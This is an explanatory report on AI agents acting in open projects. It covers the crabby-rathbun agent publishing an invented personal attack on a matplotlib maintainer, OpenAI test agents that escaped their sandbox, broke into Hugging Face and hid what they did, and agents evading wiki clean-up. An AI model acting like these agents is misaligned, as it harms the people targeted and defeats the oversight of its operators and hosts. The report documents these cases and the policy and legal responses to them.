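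The Wikimedia Foundation took a similar position later in October in a copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Its *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026) argues that the law should leave room for training AI on copyrighted material, partly because volunteers use open-source models. But it opposes a blanket right for AI companies to ignore licences, including the requirement to credit sources.

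### The cost to servers and volunteers

The traffic figures in Deckelmann's statement date from 2025, before most of the agent incidents, and describe automated traffic of all kinds.

| Measure | Figure reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Growth in bandwidth use since January 2024, largely because of bots | 50% |
| Share of the most expensive traffic that came from bots | 65% |
| Share of page views that came from bots | 35% |

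Bots account for a far larger share of serving costs than of page views, according to these figures. The figures do not measure what OpenAI's agents cost in 2026, and the Foundation has published no separate estimate.

Deckelmann wrote that volunteers are the first to encounter AI agents and have to clean up after them. Volunteers did have to read and correct TomWikiAssist's articles. In the OpenAI case, the Foundation's paid engineers probably did more of the work, because edits to test pages need little cleanup and the May outage, whoever caused it, took days to resolve.

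## Rules for AI agents in open-source projects and a chat network

Like public wikis, open-source software projects, which let anyone read and reuse their code, depend on contributions from strangers. Many of them wrote rules for AI-generated work in 2025 and 2026. In February 2026, an AI agent sent code to two projects that had such rules, matplotlib and SymPy, which are libraries for the programming language Python. Both projects rejected the code, but only matplotlib's rules covered an agent acting without a person's approval. Libera.Chat, a chat network for open-source projects, forbade such agents, but their operators kept connecting them.

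Many projects keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can propose a change by opening a "pull request". The proposal and its discussion are public immediately, but the software changes only after a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reviews the proposal and merges it.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In the second week of February, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to speed up a small part of Matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it. His four-part blog series, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is the fullest account of what followed.

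Shambaugh easily recognised the contributor as an agent. As Willison pointed out, the account's profile was full of the crab and lobster emoji associated with OpenClaw agents. Shambaugh gave two reasons for rejecting the code: Matplotlib required a person behind any new code, to limit the burden on its reviewers, and the agent had picked a task that the maintainers had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself and had spent longer describing and measuring it than making the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would not have merged the code from anyone.

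The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words called "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". It had looked through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice and of rejecting the code because he felt threatened, and it presented invented details as fact. The post was far more personal than TomWikiAssist's later blog posts about Wikipedia's editors. The agent linked to it from the pull request, published a second post about fighting "gatekeeping", and then apologised. It kept sending code to other projects.

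About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link to its blog without reading his account or the full GitHub discussion. Ars Technica then published an article attributing quotations to him that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made up the quotations.

### The anonymous operator

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. According to the statement Shambaugh published, the operator had set up the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could help scientific software. The operator told it to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

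The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. After hearing of the negative reactions, the operator told the agent to act more professionally but left it running. The agent used models from several companies in turn, so no single company could see everything it did.

OpenClaw agents read a file that describes their personality. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to "stand down", but also not to be an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh found the file remarkably tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

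Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the attack without the operator's direction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an agent. His best evidence is the account's GitHub activity, which he found had continued day and night for 59 hours, with the attack appearing eight hours in. This makes a human impostor unlikely. It is weaker evidence against a human instruction, because one short message would have been enough, and no outsider has the operator's messages to the agent. The operator also had good reason to play down any part in the attack. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cast doubt on claims about autonomous agents in general, since much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents, had clearly come from people.

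Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account soon became inactive. Matplotlib's rule had kept the agent's code out of the project, but it could not stop the agent from publishing on its own website or approaching other projects. Only the operator could stop that, and nobody would have known whom to ask if the operator had stayed silent. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to the operators responsible for them.

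### Six policies compared

*Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compares the AI policies of six organisations as of May 2026. Three are single projects: matplotlib, the algebra library SymPy, and the compiler toolkit LLVM. The other three, the OpenInfra Foundation, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation, each support many projects. The study scored each policy on six subjects, from 0 if the policy does not mention the subject to 5 if it has a mandatory rule that covers autonomous agents and includes a way to check or enforce it.

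| Subject | LLVM | matplotlib | OpenInfra | SymPy | Apache | Linux Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Responsibility for the contribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Licensing and copyright | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Enforcement | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Maintainers' workload | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
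| Total out of 30 | 20 | 18 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 7 |

The study found that only LLVM and matplotlib explicitly address agents that act without a person approving each step. The other four make "the contributor" responsible and don't cover contributions that no person made.

The totals are less useful, because they combine categories that matter more to some organisations than to others. Apache and the Linux Foundation wrote mainly about copyright, a legal concern for foundations, while matplotlib and SymPy wrote mainly about reducing their reviewers' workload. OpenInfra ties with matplotlib even though OpenInfra doesn't ban agents. The scoring is also inconsistent with the study's scale. A four or five is supposed to require a rule that addresses autonomous agents, yet OpenInfra got a five for disclosure and Apache got a four for licensing. Manita and Amari recommend that other researchers repeat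 the scoring before anyone treats the scale as stable.

Outside the six, rules against autonomous agents are more common than the study might suggest. SciPy's *AI Policy* and NumPy's *AI Policy* both forbid an agent to write code and submit it on its own. Ibis' *Automated Code and AI* forbids this when no person has reviewed the code. SciPy and NumPy are two of the most widely used scientific libraries for Python. SciPy based its policy largely on SymPy's, after *Proposal for SciPy to adopt the same AI policy as SymPy* called for a written policy that maintainers could point to without a long argument over its wording. SciPy's version has a section on agents, which fills the gap the study found in SymPy's. Drupal, a project that makes software for running websites, has a disclosure policy and acknowledges that its terms of service will need clearer rules on agents acting for contributors.

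None of the six policies limits how much anyone can submit, whereas English Wikipedia's bot policy limits how fast bots can edit. Manita and Amari also found no such protection for reviewers in the regulatory frameworks they examined, including the EU's AI Act, which divides duties between providers and deployers. They cite curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, as an example of the resulting burden. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, stopped offering rewards for security reports through the platform HackerOne in February 2026. Reports were arriving at about eight times the normal rate and none proved valid, compared with more than 15% in the past.

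### Why only one of the two rules applied

Matplotlib's rule, as it stood in February, made it "strictly forbidden to post AI generated content to issues or PRs via automated tooling", including bots and agents. (An issue is a public report of a bug or task, and a PR is a pull request.) Offenders risked a ban or a report to GitHub. The rule covered the agent because it forbade a way of submitting work, so a maintainer could apply it without knowing who the operator was, or whether there was one.

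Jehudi (2026) quotes this wording in a message to the mailing list of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, where a developer had called a vote on copying the rule. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now has different wording, which lists as unacceptable "External AI tooling (e.g. bots, agents) directly interacting with the project". Manita and Amari quote this later version as the one that matplotlib enforced in February, but the two versions are the same in substance.

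SymPy's contributors began discussing poor AI-generated pull requests on their mailing list in October 2025. In January 2026, Jason Moore drafted the project's policy, which required contributors to understand their code and be able to defend it. He wrote it for people who use AI tools. When crabby-rathbun opened a pull request on 11 or 12 February, SymPy's contributors recognised the account and raised the problem on the mailing list. One wrote that with an agent "no human will be held accountable".

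Meurer (2024), in *SWE-agent paper uses SymPy*, had already asked people not to let AI tools open pull requests to SymPy automatically. He welcomed their help in finding and fixing bugs, but thought a person should submit the pull requests. The policy of January 2026 did not make this request a rule.

On 13 February Jassem Manita, later the first author of the study, proposed an amendment to cover autonomous agents. His pull request closed on 9 March without being merged, and the issue he had opened about the gap was still open on 7 May. The study does not explain why the amendment failed. SymPy's maintainers may have seen little need for it, since they had rejected the agent's code without it.

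Manita and Amari argue that policies relying on reviewers' discretion are insufficient, and cite the agent's repeated submissions as evidence. But the agent continued to approach other projects after matplotlib turned it away, so its submissions don't show that matplotlib's rule worked better. Any maintainer can decline any pull request, but an explicit rule saves maintainers from justifying each refusal and gives advance warning to operators who read it. Manita also had a personal interest in the question, because he had proposed the amendment himself.

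SymPy still treats using AI to find a bug differently from using it to communicate. Ernest (2026), in *AI-assisted SymPy audit*, asked whether the project wanted reports of bugs that an AI had found and people had checked. Moore replied on 30 June that SymPy accepts reports of bugs found by any method, but expects the communication to come from people.

### LLVM's requirement of a human in the loop

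LLVM lets contributors use any tool they like, but "there must be a human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a language model produces before asking anyone else to look at it, and they remain fully accountable for it. This rule "bans agents that take action in our digital spaces without human approval". The policy covers comments, bug reports and design proposals as well as code. Contributors must also label work that contains a substantial amount of AI-generated content, and they may not use AI on tasks reserved for beginners.

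LLVM's policy is meant to protect reviewers' time. Maintainers used to look at nearly every proposal because sending one suggested that the sender might become a long-term contributor. Language models reduce the work of writing a proposal but not the work of checking it. Under the policy, a contribution is "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than it is worth to the project. Maintainers respond to an extractive contribution with a standard message asking the contributor to justify it. If it doesn't improve, they ask moderators to lock the discussion.

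LLVM also allows exceptions, through a process similar to Wikipedia's bot approval. Its project council approved one program that uses a language model to maintain certain build files, which describe how to assemble the software, and will judge any further requests individually. A contributor to the discussion *[RFC] LLVM AI tool policy* pointed out that the project had long discouraged automated bulk changes, even with very simple scripts, and had allowed them only with the community's prior approval. In that view, the new policy continued an old one. Alex announced there for the project council that it had accepted the policy after finding broad support.

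Manita and Amari say the ban predates the matplotlib incident, but they report no case in which an autonomous agent tested it. They also describe it as stricter than it is, saying that contributors must answer reviewers' questions without going back to the AI. Under the policy, contributors should be able to answer questions and are discouraged from passing reviewers' feedback to a language model, but they aren't forbidden to consult one. A maintainer could hardly tell whether a contributor had done so, since an agent can also write a fluent answer.

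### Libera.Chat and agents that may wander

Libera.Chat runs a network for IRC, an old text chat system divided into rooms called channels. According to its *Network policies*, a Swedish non-profit provides the service and volunteers from around the world operate it. People open and manage their own channels, but staff can ban anyone who breaks the network's general rules.

The chat network Libera.Chat allowed language models under its first guidelines on them, as long as operators told people when they were dealing with one and got permission before running one in somebody else's channel. Operators were responsible for what their programs wrote. A policy update in 2026 replaced these guidelines.

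Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that OpenClaw agents and agents running on Hermes, similar software from the company Nous Research, kept arriving although the policies forbade them. No single rule bans agents by name. The ban follows from three rules together:

- Staff assume that a language model may take any action its software allows, even without a reason.
- Bots may not join a channel without permission from the people who run it.
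- Staff may ban software that is prone to breaking these rules when someone sets it up badly.

Staff therefore have to assume that an agent whose software lets it join channels by itself will eventually enter one where it has no permission. The meeting reaffirmed a ban on any agent software that could in theory "wander" like this, and cited earlier agents that had caused trouble for their operators. The ban applies to what the software can do, so an operator cannot comply just by promising that the agent will behave.

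This rule is hard on a careful operator who has permission for one channel and wants the agent to stay there, but the staff cannot see an agent's instructions or know how well it will follow them. OpenAI had apparently not allowed the agents on DseWiki to post on the web, but the agents found sites where they could post. An operator can still comply by using software that gives the model no means of joining another channel.

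Several operators had written emails suggesting that they believed the policy did not cover their software, for reasons not recorded in the minutes. Some may have got the idea of using Libera.Chat from the software's instructions. The set-up guide from Nous Research uses Libera.Chat's address as its example. OpenClaw's *IRC* guide lists Libera.Chat among common public networks, but recommends a private server for communication between bots.

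Participants at the meeting considered naming the banned software in the policy but decided against it. The staff had deliberately left out examples because they thought agents and operators tended to look for their own software in such a list and conclude that they were exempt if it was missing. This is a reasonable precaution, since new agent software appears often. But it means operators have to work out the ban from three general rules, and the emails suggest that some did not. The participants agreed to explain the matter in the network's FAQ and to reconsider the policy in January 2027.

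It also discussed a label for bots and leaned towards requiring one for any bot that posts text from a language model, but postponed the decision. A staff member writing as She later announced in *New And Upcoming Features* that the label was available. Libera.Chat strongly recommends the label but doesn't require it. A new setting lets channel operators keep out labelled bots they haven't invited. Since bots apply the label to themselves, an agent without it can still enter like a person. The label also doesn't show who is responsible for the bot.

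### How the types of rule compare

These projects use four main types of rule, and most combine several.

| Rule | Examples | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on agents acting alone | matplotlib, LLVM, SciPy | Maintainers can refuse work without judging its quality or finding the operator | Hard to apply to an agent that hides what it is |
| Human review before submission | LLVM, Ibis | Moves the first check from the volunteers to the contributor | Outsiders cannot see whether the review took place |
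| Disclosure of AI use | OpenInfra, SciPy | Tells reviewers how a contribution came about | Depends on honesty and doesn't reduce the number of submissions |
| Permission from the host | Libera.Chat, LLVM's exceptions | Settles where a program may act before it starts | Operators may not ask, or may think the rule is not about them |

A ban and a requirement of human review overlap, and LLVM derives one from the other. They differ when a person has checked the work but an agent submits it. LLVM's rule allows this if the person approved the submission, while matplotlib's wording forbids it, so Jehudi objected to copying that wording into NuttX's rules. Someone whose first language is not English might write the code themselves, use AI to explain it to reviewers, and then naturally let an agent submit the result. Jehudi wanted to penalise only agents that made low-value contributions. That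 would be fairer to careful contributors, but maintainers would have to read each submission before rejecting it, and a main purpose of the rule was to save them that work.

Disclosure restrains an agent least, because a program can fill in a form as easily as a person can. Disclosure still helped in February, when crabby-rathbun made little effort to hide what it was. Even with disclosure, it may be unclear who is posting from an account. In the forum discussion *I am concerned about LLM code in Python*, a SymPy contributor complained that a bot and the person controlling it had apparently posted from the same GitHub account, so nobody could tell them apart. Wikipedia's bot policy avoids this by requiring a separate account for the bot.

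The experience of software projects applies only partly to wikis. Maintainers review code before it becomes part of the software, so they can reject bad work even if they don't recognise that an agent wrote it. Most wiki edits appear immediately. When a software project requires human review of an agent's work, the contributor checks the code first and a maintainer checks it again. On a wiki, the operator's review may be the only one before publication.

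Like wiki edits, comments on GitHub and messages on Libera.Chat appear immediately. Matplotlib's review process protected its code, but it did not protect Shambaugh from a blog post on a site the project did not control.

There is also little evidence on whether the rules work. It comes mainly from one conspicuous agent at two projects, and Libera.Chat's minutes do not include the number of agents that arrived or that staff removed. Manita and Amari could count only incidents that somebody noticed, so their study cannot show how often these projects merged an agent's work believing that a person had sent it.

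## Lawsuits over AI agents' access to websites

No court is known to have ruled on an AI agent that edited a wiki. In the closest decision, from August 2026, a US appeals court concluded that the person using an AI shopping assistant, not the company that made it, was accessing Amazon's website. Two later lawsuits accuse OpenAI of breaking California law when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Older cases suggest that an agent does not commit unlawful access just by editing a page that anyone may edit, although its operator may still have broken the site's terms of use.

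### Four claims a website owner can bring

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It forbids intentionally accessing a protected computer "without authorization" or exceeding the access one has, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Nearly every computer connected to the internet counts as protected. The act is a criminal law, but victims can also sue if they lost at least $5,000 within a year, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

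The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act doesn't define "without authorization". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court ruled that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the act covers entering off-limits parts of a computer, not the use of permitted information for a bad purpose. Courts now tend to give more weight to whether a visitor got past a barrier, such as a password, than to whether the visitor broke a rule.

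California's computer crime law, section 502 of its Penal Code, is broader. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. It also covers adding or changing data without permission, which fits an unwanted wiki edit better than "access" does. Only the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data can sue under it.

A website's operator can also sue for breach of contract if a visitor agreed to the site's terms of use. Wikimedia's terms forbid automated uses that disrupt its sites or that the community has not approved. According to Wikipedia's editing page, anyone who publishes a change agrees to these terms.

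The fourth claim, trespass to chattels, means interfering with someone else's movable property, which includes computers. In California the owner must show that the visitor damaged the system or impaired how it worked, or threatened to. The state's Supreme Court established this in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a case about a former employee who sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel staff. Intel lost because its computers worked normally. The court did not count the time staff spent reading the emails and trying to block them as harm to the computers.

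### Whether a block withdraws permission

Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's accounts on several social networks. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it used this access to send promotional messages through Facebook. In 2008 Facebook sent the company a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but the company switched to other addresses. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, ruled that the company's access after the letter was unauthorised even though its users had agreed to it, as Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* recounts.

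The court gave more weight to the letter than to the block. It wrote that getting around an IP address block would not by itself violate the CFAA, because blocked visitors may not notice the block or may think that someone else at the same address caused it. It also said that breaking a website's terms of use alone does not violate the CFAA.

The same court treated public pages differently in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ Labs collected LinkedIn profiles that anyone could read without an account and used them to predict which employees were likely to quit. LinkedIn sent a cease-and-desist letter and tried to block hiQ's programs. The court upheld a preliminary order that let hiQ continue, reasoning that "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages anyone can see without authorisation. Ropes & Gray summarises the court as holding such collection lawful under the act, which is slightly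 too strong, because at this preliminary stage the court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions.

hiQ still lost the wider dispute. A trial court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting the data and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

Neither case involved a site that anyone can edit. If a court extended the reasoning in *hiQ* to editing, an unblocked account would need no permission to edit an open wiki. A blocked account is different, because Wikipedia's software refuses its edits and shows the user who imposed the block and why. Facebook's IP address block gave no such notice. An operator who read that message and then opened a new account would look much like Power Ventures. The operator could reply that there was still no real barrier, because Wikipedia lets anyone open an account.

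A message to the operator would help the website's case, especially if it clearly forbade further editing, but editors can send one only if they know who the operator is. On Wikipedia, a court may also have to decide who can withdraw permission, because volunteers impose most blocks while the Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers. The court would probably accept a volunteer's block as the Foundation's own, since the Foundation's terms recognise the community's power to block users.

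### Amazon v. Perplexity

Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional agent called the Assistant that can find and buy products. When a user asks for something on Amazon, the Assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. But only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon, as National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains.

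Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it did not allow the company's AI products in its store. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter of 31 October 2025, demanded that Perplexity stop "disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser" and identify its agents. Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November under the CFAA and the California statute. Its complaint, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025), compared Perplexity to an intruder whose "trespass involves code rather than a lockpick". Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

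On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. Relying on *Power Ventures*, she found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both laws by continuing after the letter. She barred its agents from Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit suspended her order about a week later, as SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported.

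Perplexity argued on appeal that its agent acted no differently from a person using a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). On 4 August three judges cancelled the injunction. Judge Milan Smith wrote for them that the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, contacted Amazon, so it was the user who accessed the site. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. The California claim failed for the same reason, although Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the California statute treats access more broadly.

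The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy also welcomed the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), but noted that it was narrow. The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for torts (civil wrongs such as trespass) and said Amazon could still regulate its users through terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked where this left users, whom Amazon might now be able to sue instead.

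Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to review the decision, but the court left it in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If that statement was about how Comet connects to Amazon, the accusation could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

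Amazon had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, the evening before. Muse's users saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated conditions Amazon's customers had agreed to. Amazon could block Muse without winning a lawsuit, but first had to recognise it, and Amazon says Muse does not identify itself.

The amended suit against Perplexity is still going on. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about what Perplexity's own employees did, might be viable, according to Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026). On 1 December, Eslinger reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* that the judge had dismissed part of the suit but let the claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

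### The suits over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, about 700 AI agents escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were trying to complete the test, and they tried to hide what they had done.

Hugging Face indicated it would not take legal action, and in September the chip company Nvidia agreed to buy it. Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), then decided that somebody should sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued seven weeks later. Both cases are in San Francisco Superior Court.

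| | LASST's suit | California's suit |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Defendants | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | The same two, and 100 parties not yet named |
| Claims | Unfair competition, based on violations of the state's computer crime statute | Unfair competition and public nuisance |
| What the plaintiff wants | An order against unauthorised access to other people's systems, and safer development | Monitoring and secure testing, repayment of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation |
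| OpenAI's public response | The suit is "completely without merit" | The suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has found |
| Stage | No ruling reported | No ruling reported |

LASST relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff challenge a business practice because it breaks another law. It cannot sue directly under the computer crime statute because it does not claim that anyone hacked its own computers. To sue under the unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. LASST says the break-in forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports.

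A 2023 California Supreme Court ruling gives that argument some support. The court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's practices, as long as that work was not for the lawsuit itself. OpenAI could reply that explaining the dangers of AI is part of LASST's usual work.

LASST also has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". It alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Atkins' *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint also cites a new California law against blaming the AI's autonomy.

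The August ruling for Perplexity may help LASST. If an agent is a tool, a court has to look for the person or company using it, and OpenAI was running these agents itself. But the ruling does not settle whether a company "knowingly" accesses a system when its agents do so against the company's wishes. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes OpenAI as writing in August that capable agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

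Bonta's case depends less on what OpenAI knew about this particular attack. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about the safety of its testing. The public nuisance claim concerns harm to a community or a considerable number of people, so the state can bring it without Hugging Face's involvement.

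Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the figure is not a count of cyberattacks. Some incidents were serious. For example, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June.

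Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to the technical and independent reports it had published, its stronger safeguards and its framework for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. These steps may weaken the state's case for a court order, but they don't rebut the claim that the safeguards were inadequate in July.

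The penalties would probably matter little to OpenAI unless the court counts a very large number of violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000 per defendant. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models, or to give up profits, could cost far more.

The two suits could matter to wikis because neither plaintiff owns the system the agents entered. A volunteer who runs a small wiki is unlikely to sue a large AI company, but a nonprofit or a state might. Whitmer said LASST's legal theory would apply equally to other incidents, including those involving other AI companies.

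### TomWikiAssist and Wikipedia's terms

No court has applied these tests to TomWikiAssist or DseWiki, so their likely results are inferences from cases about other websites.

Under the August ruling's reasoning, Bryan Jacobs, who ran TomWikiAssist, would probably count as the person who accessed Wikipedia. Anthropic, whose model chose the agent's next steps, would be in roughly Perplexity's position. Jacobs deliberately sent the agent to Wikipedia, so he could hardly deny that he intended the access.

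The Wikimedia Foundation could argue that the access was unauthorised because Wikipedia requires approval before a bot edits. Jacobs could answer that this is a rule of use, and that under *Power Ventures* breaking such a rule is not enough to make access unauthorised. Wikipedia's software also accepted the agent's edits as it would accept anyone's. Jacobs's argument seems stronger, at least for the period before the block.

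After the block, the account wrote only on its own talk page, which the block had left open, and it is not known to have returned under another name. Jacobs apparently changed the agent's code so that the editors' stop string no longer worked, but the string was only text addressed to a language model and did not block access to Wikipedia's servers. The Foundation would also struggle to show a $5,000 loss, since unpaid volunteers did nearly all the work.

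A contract claim would have a better chance because Wikimedia's terms forbid unapproved automation. California's law on electronic contracts allows a program to make a contract for the person using it, even if nobody reviewed what the program did. That would weaken any argument Jacobs might make that only the agent accepted the terms. The Foundation could show a breach but hardly any financial damage, so the most useful result would be a court order to stay away. A trespass claim would almost certainly fail, since the account edited at a human pace and there is no sign that it slowed Wikipedia's servers.

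### DseWiki: spam or unlawful access

The August ruling would probably protect OpenAI much less than it protected Perplexity. In a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the judges noted that Perplexity's Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on a user's direction. OpenAI had no customer directing its agents on DseWiki, and nearly all the suspicious edits came from data centres rather than a user's browser.

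OpenAI could also argue from *hiQ* that nobody needed the wiki's permission, because DseWiki let anyone edit without logging in. It could also say that it never intended the agents to edit the wiki, since it had apparently not allowed them to post on the web. The wiki's owner might reply that OpenAI intentionally sent the agents onto the web, and that this is the access that counts, whatever they did there. The California statute's wording about causing access would make that argument easier.

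The moderator's deletions are the best evidence that the agents were unwelcome. The agents evidently noticed them and tried to evade the clean-up. But deleting a page does not bar its author from the site. Nobody is known to have sent OpenAI a demand to stop, and the moderator had no confirmed operator to contact. Under the reasoning in *Power Ventures*, the deletions alone probably gave too little notice.

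The edits of 1 and 2 July are harder to defend. The researchers believe OpenAI employees visited the wiki before the main activity stopped on 22 June. If so, the company could have seen the deleted pages and kept its agents away. But knowing that a moderator is deleting spam is different from being told to leave.

Reuters compared the activity to spam, and Lukasz Olejnik called it attempted hacking, a charge OpenAI disputes. The two descriptions may fit different parts of the episode. Posting on an open page is probably not unauthorised access, even thousands of times and under a name that resembles an administrator's. Trying to enter parts of the server closed to visitors could violate the CFAA, which covers attempts, but the agents' messages about such attacks do not prove that any agent made one.

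The other claims look weak. Coverage of DseWiki mentions no terms of use that editors had to accept, and without them there may be no contract to break. A trespass claim would need evidence that the edits impaired the server, and nobody has reported that the site slowed down, even in the busiest week. Under *Hamidi*, the moderator's hours of clean-up would not count as harm to the computer. However, the wiki's host is in Austria, so a court there or in Germany might apply different rules.

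A trespass claim would fit the Wikimedia Foundation's outage in May much better, because the Wikidata Query Service was impaired. The Foundation would still have to prove that OpenAI's agents caused a meaningful part of the outage, which neither organisation has confirmed.

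## Who is responsible: operator, software maker or model developer

The operators of the AI agents that have edited wikis bear at least some responsibility for what the agents did, because they chose to run an unpredictable program on someone else's website. This holds even when the operator did not order an act and neither the software maker nor the model developer expected it, although some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible for such acts. A wiki that knows whom to hold responsible may still get no money from a court, because it is doubtful that unpaid clean-up work counts as damage.

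### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). According to the legal paper *Operational Agency* (2026), he argued that learning machines create situations in which the usual way of holding a manufacturer or operator responsible breaks down. People normally blame a machine's operator because the operator has control over it and can predict what it will do and step in. If a machine learns its behaviour from experience, nobody can predict that behaviour, and Matthias thought it would be unfair to blame anyone for it.

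Applied to an agent on a wiki, the argument has five steps:

1. The agent cannot be responsible, because it is not a person.
2. People are responsible only for acts they could foresee and control.
3. The operator set a general goal and could not foresee the particular edit.
4. The software maker and the model developer never saw the task, so they could not foresee the edit either.
5. Nobody else was involved, so nobody is responsible.

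Most language models do not learn in Matthias's sense while an agent is running. Their developers train them beforehand and can test the result, although the notes an agent keeps may change how it acts later. Matthias's argument still partly applies, because developers cannot test a model on every page an agent might edit.

Lawyers mostly accept that an AI agent cannot itself be responsible. Tort law, which deals with compensation for harm, treats AI systems as objects no matter how independently they act, according to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025).

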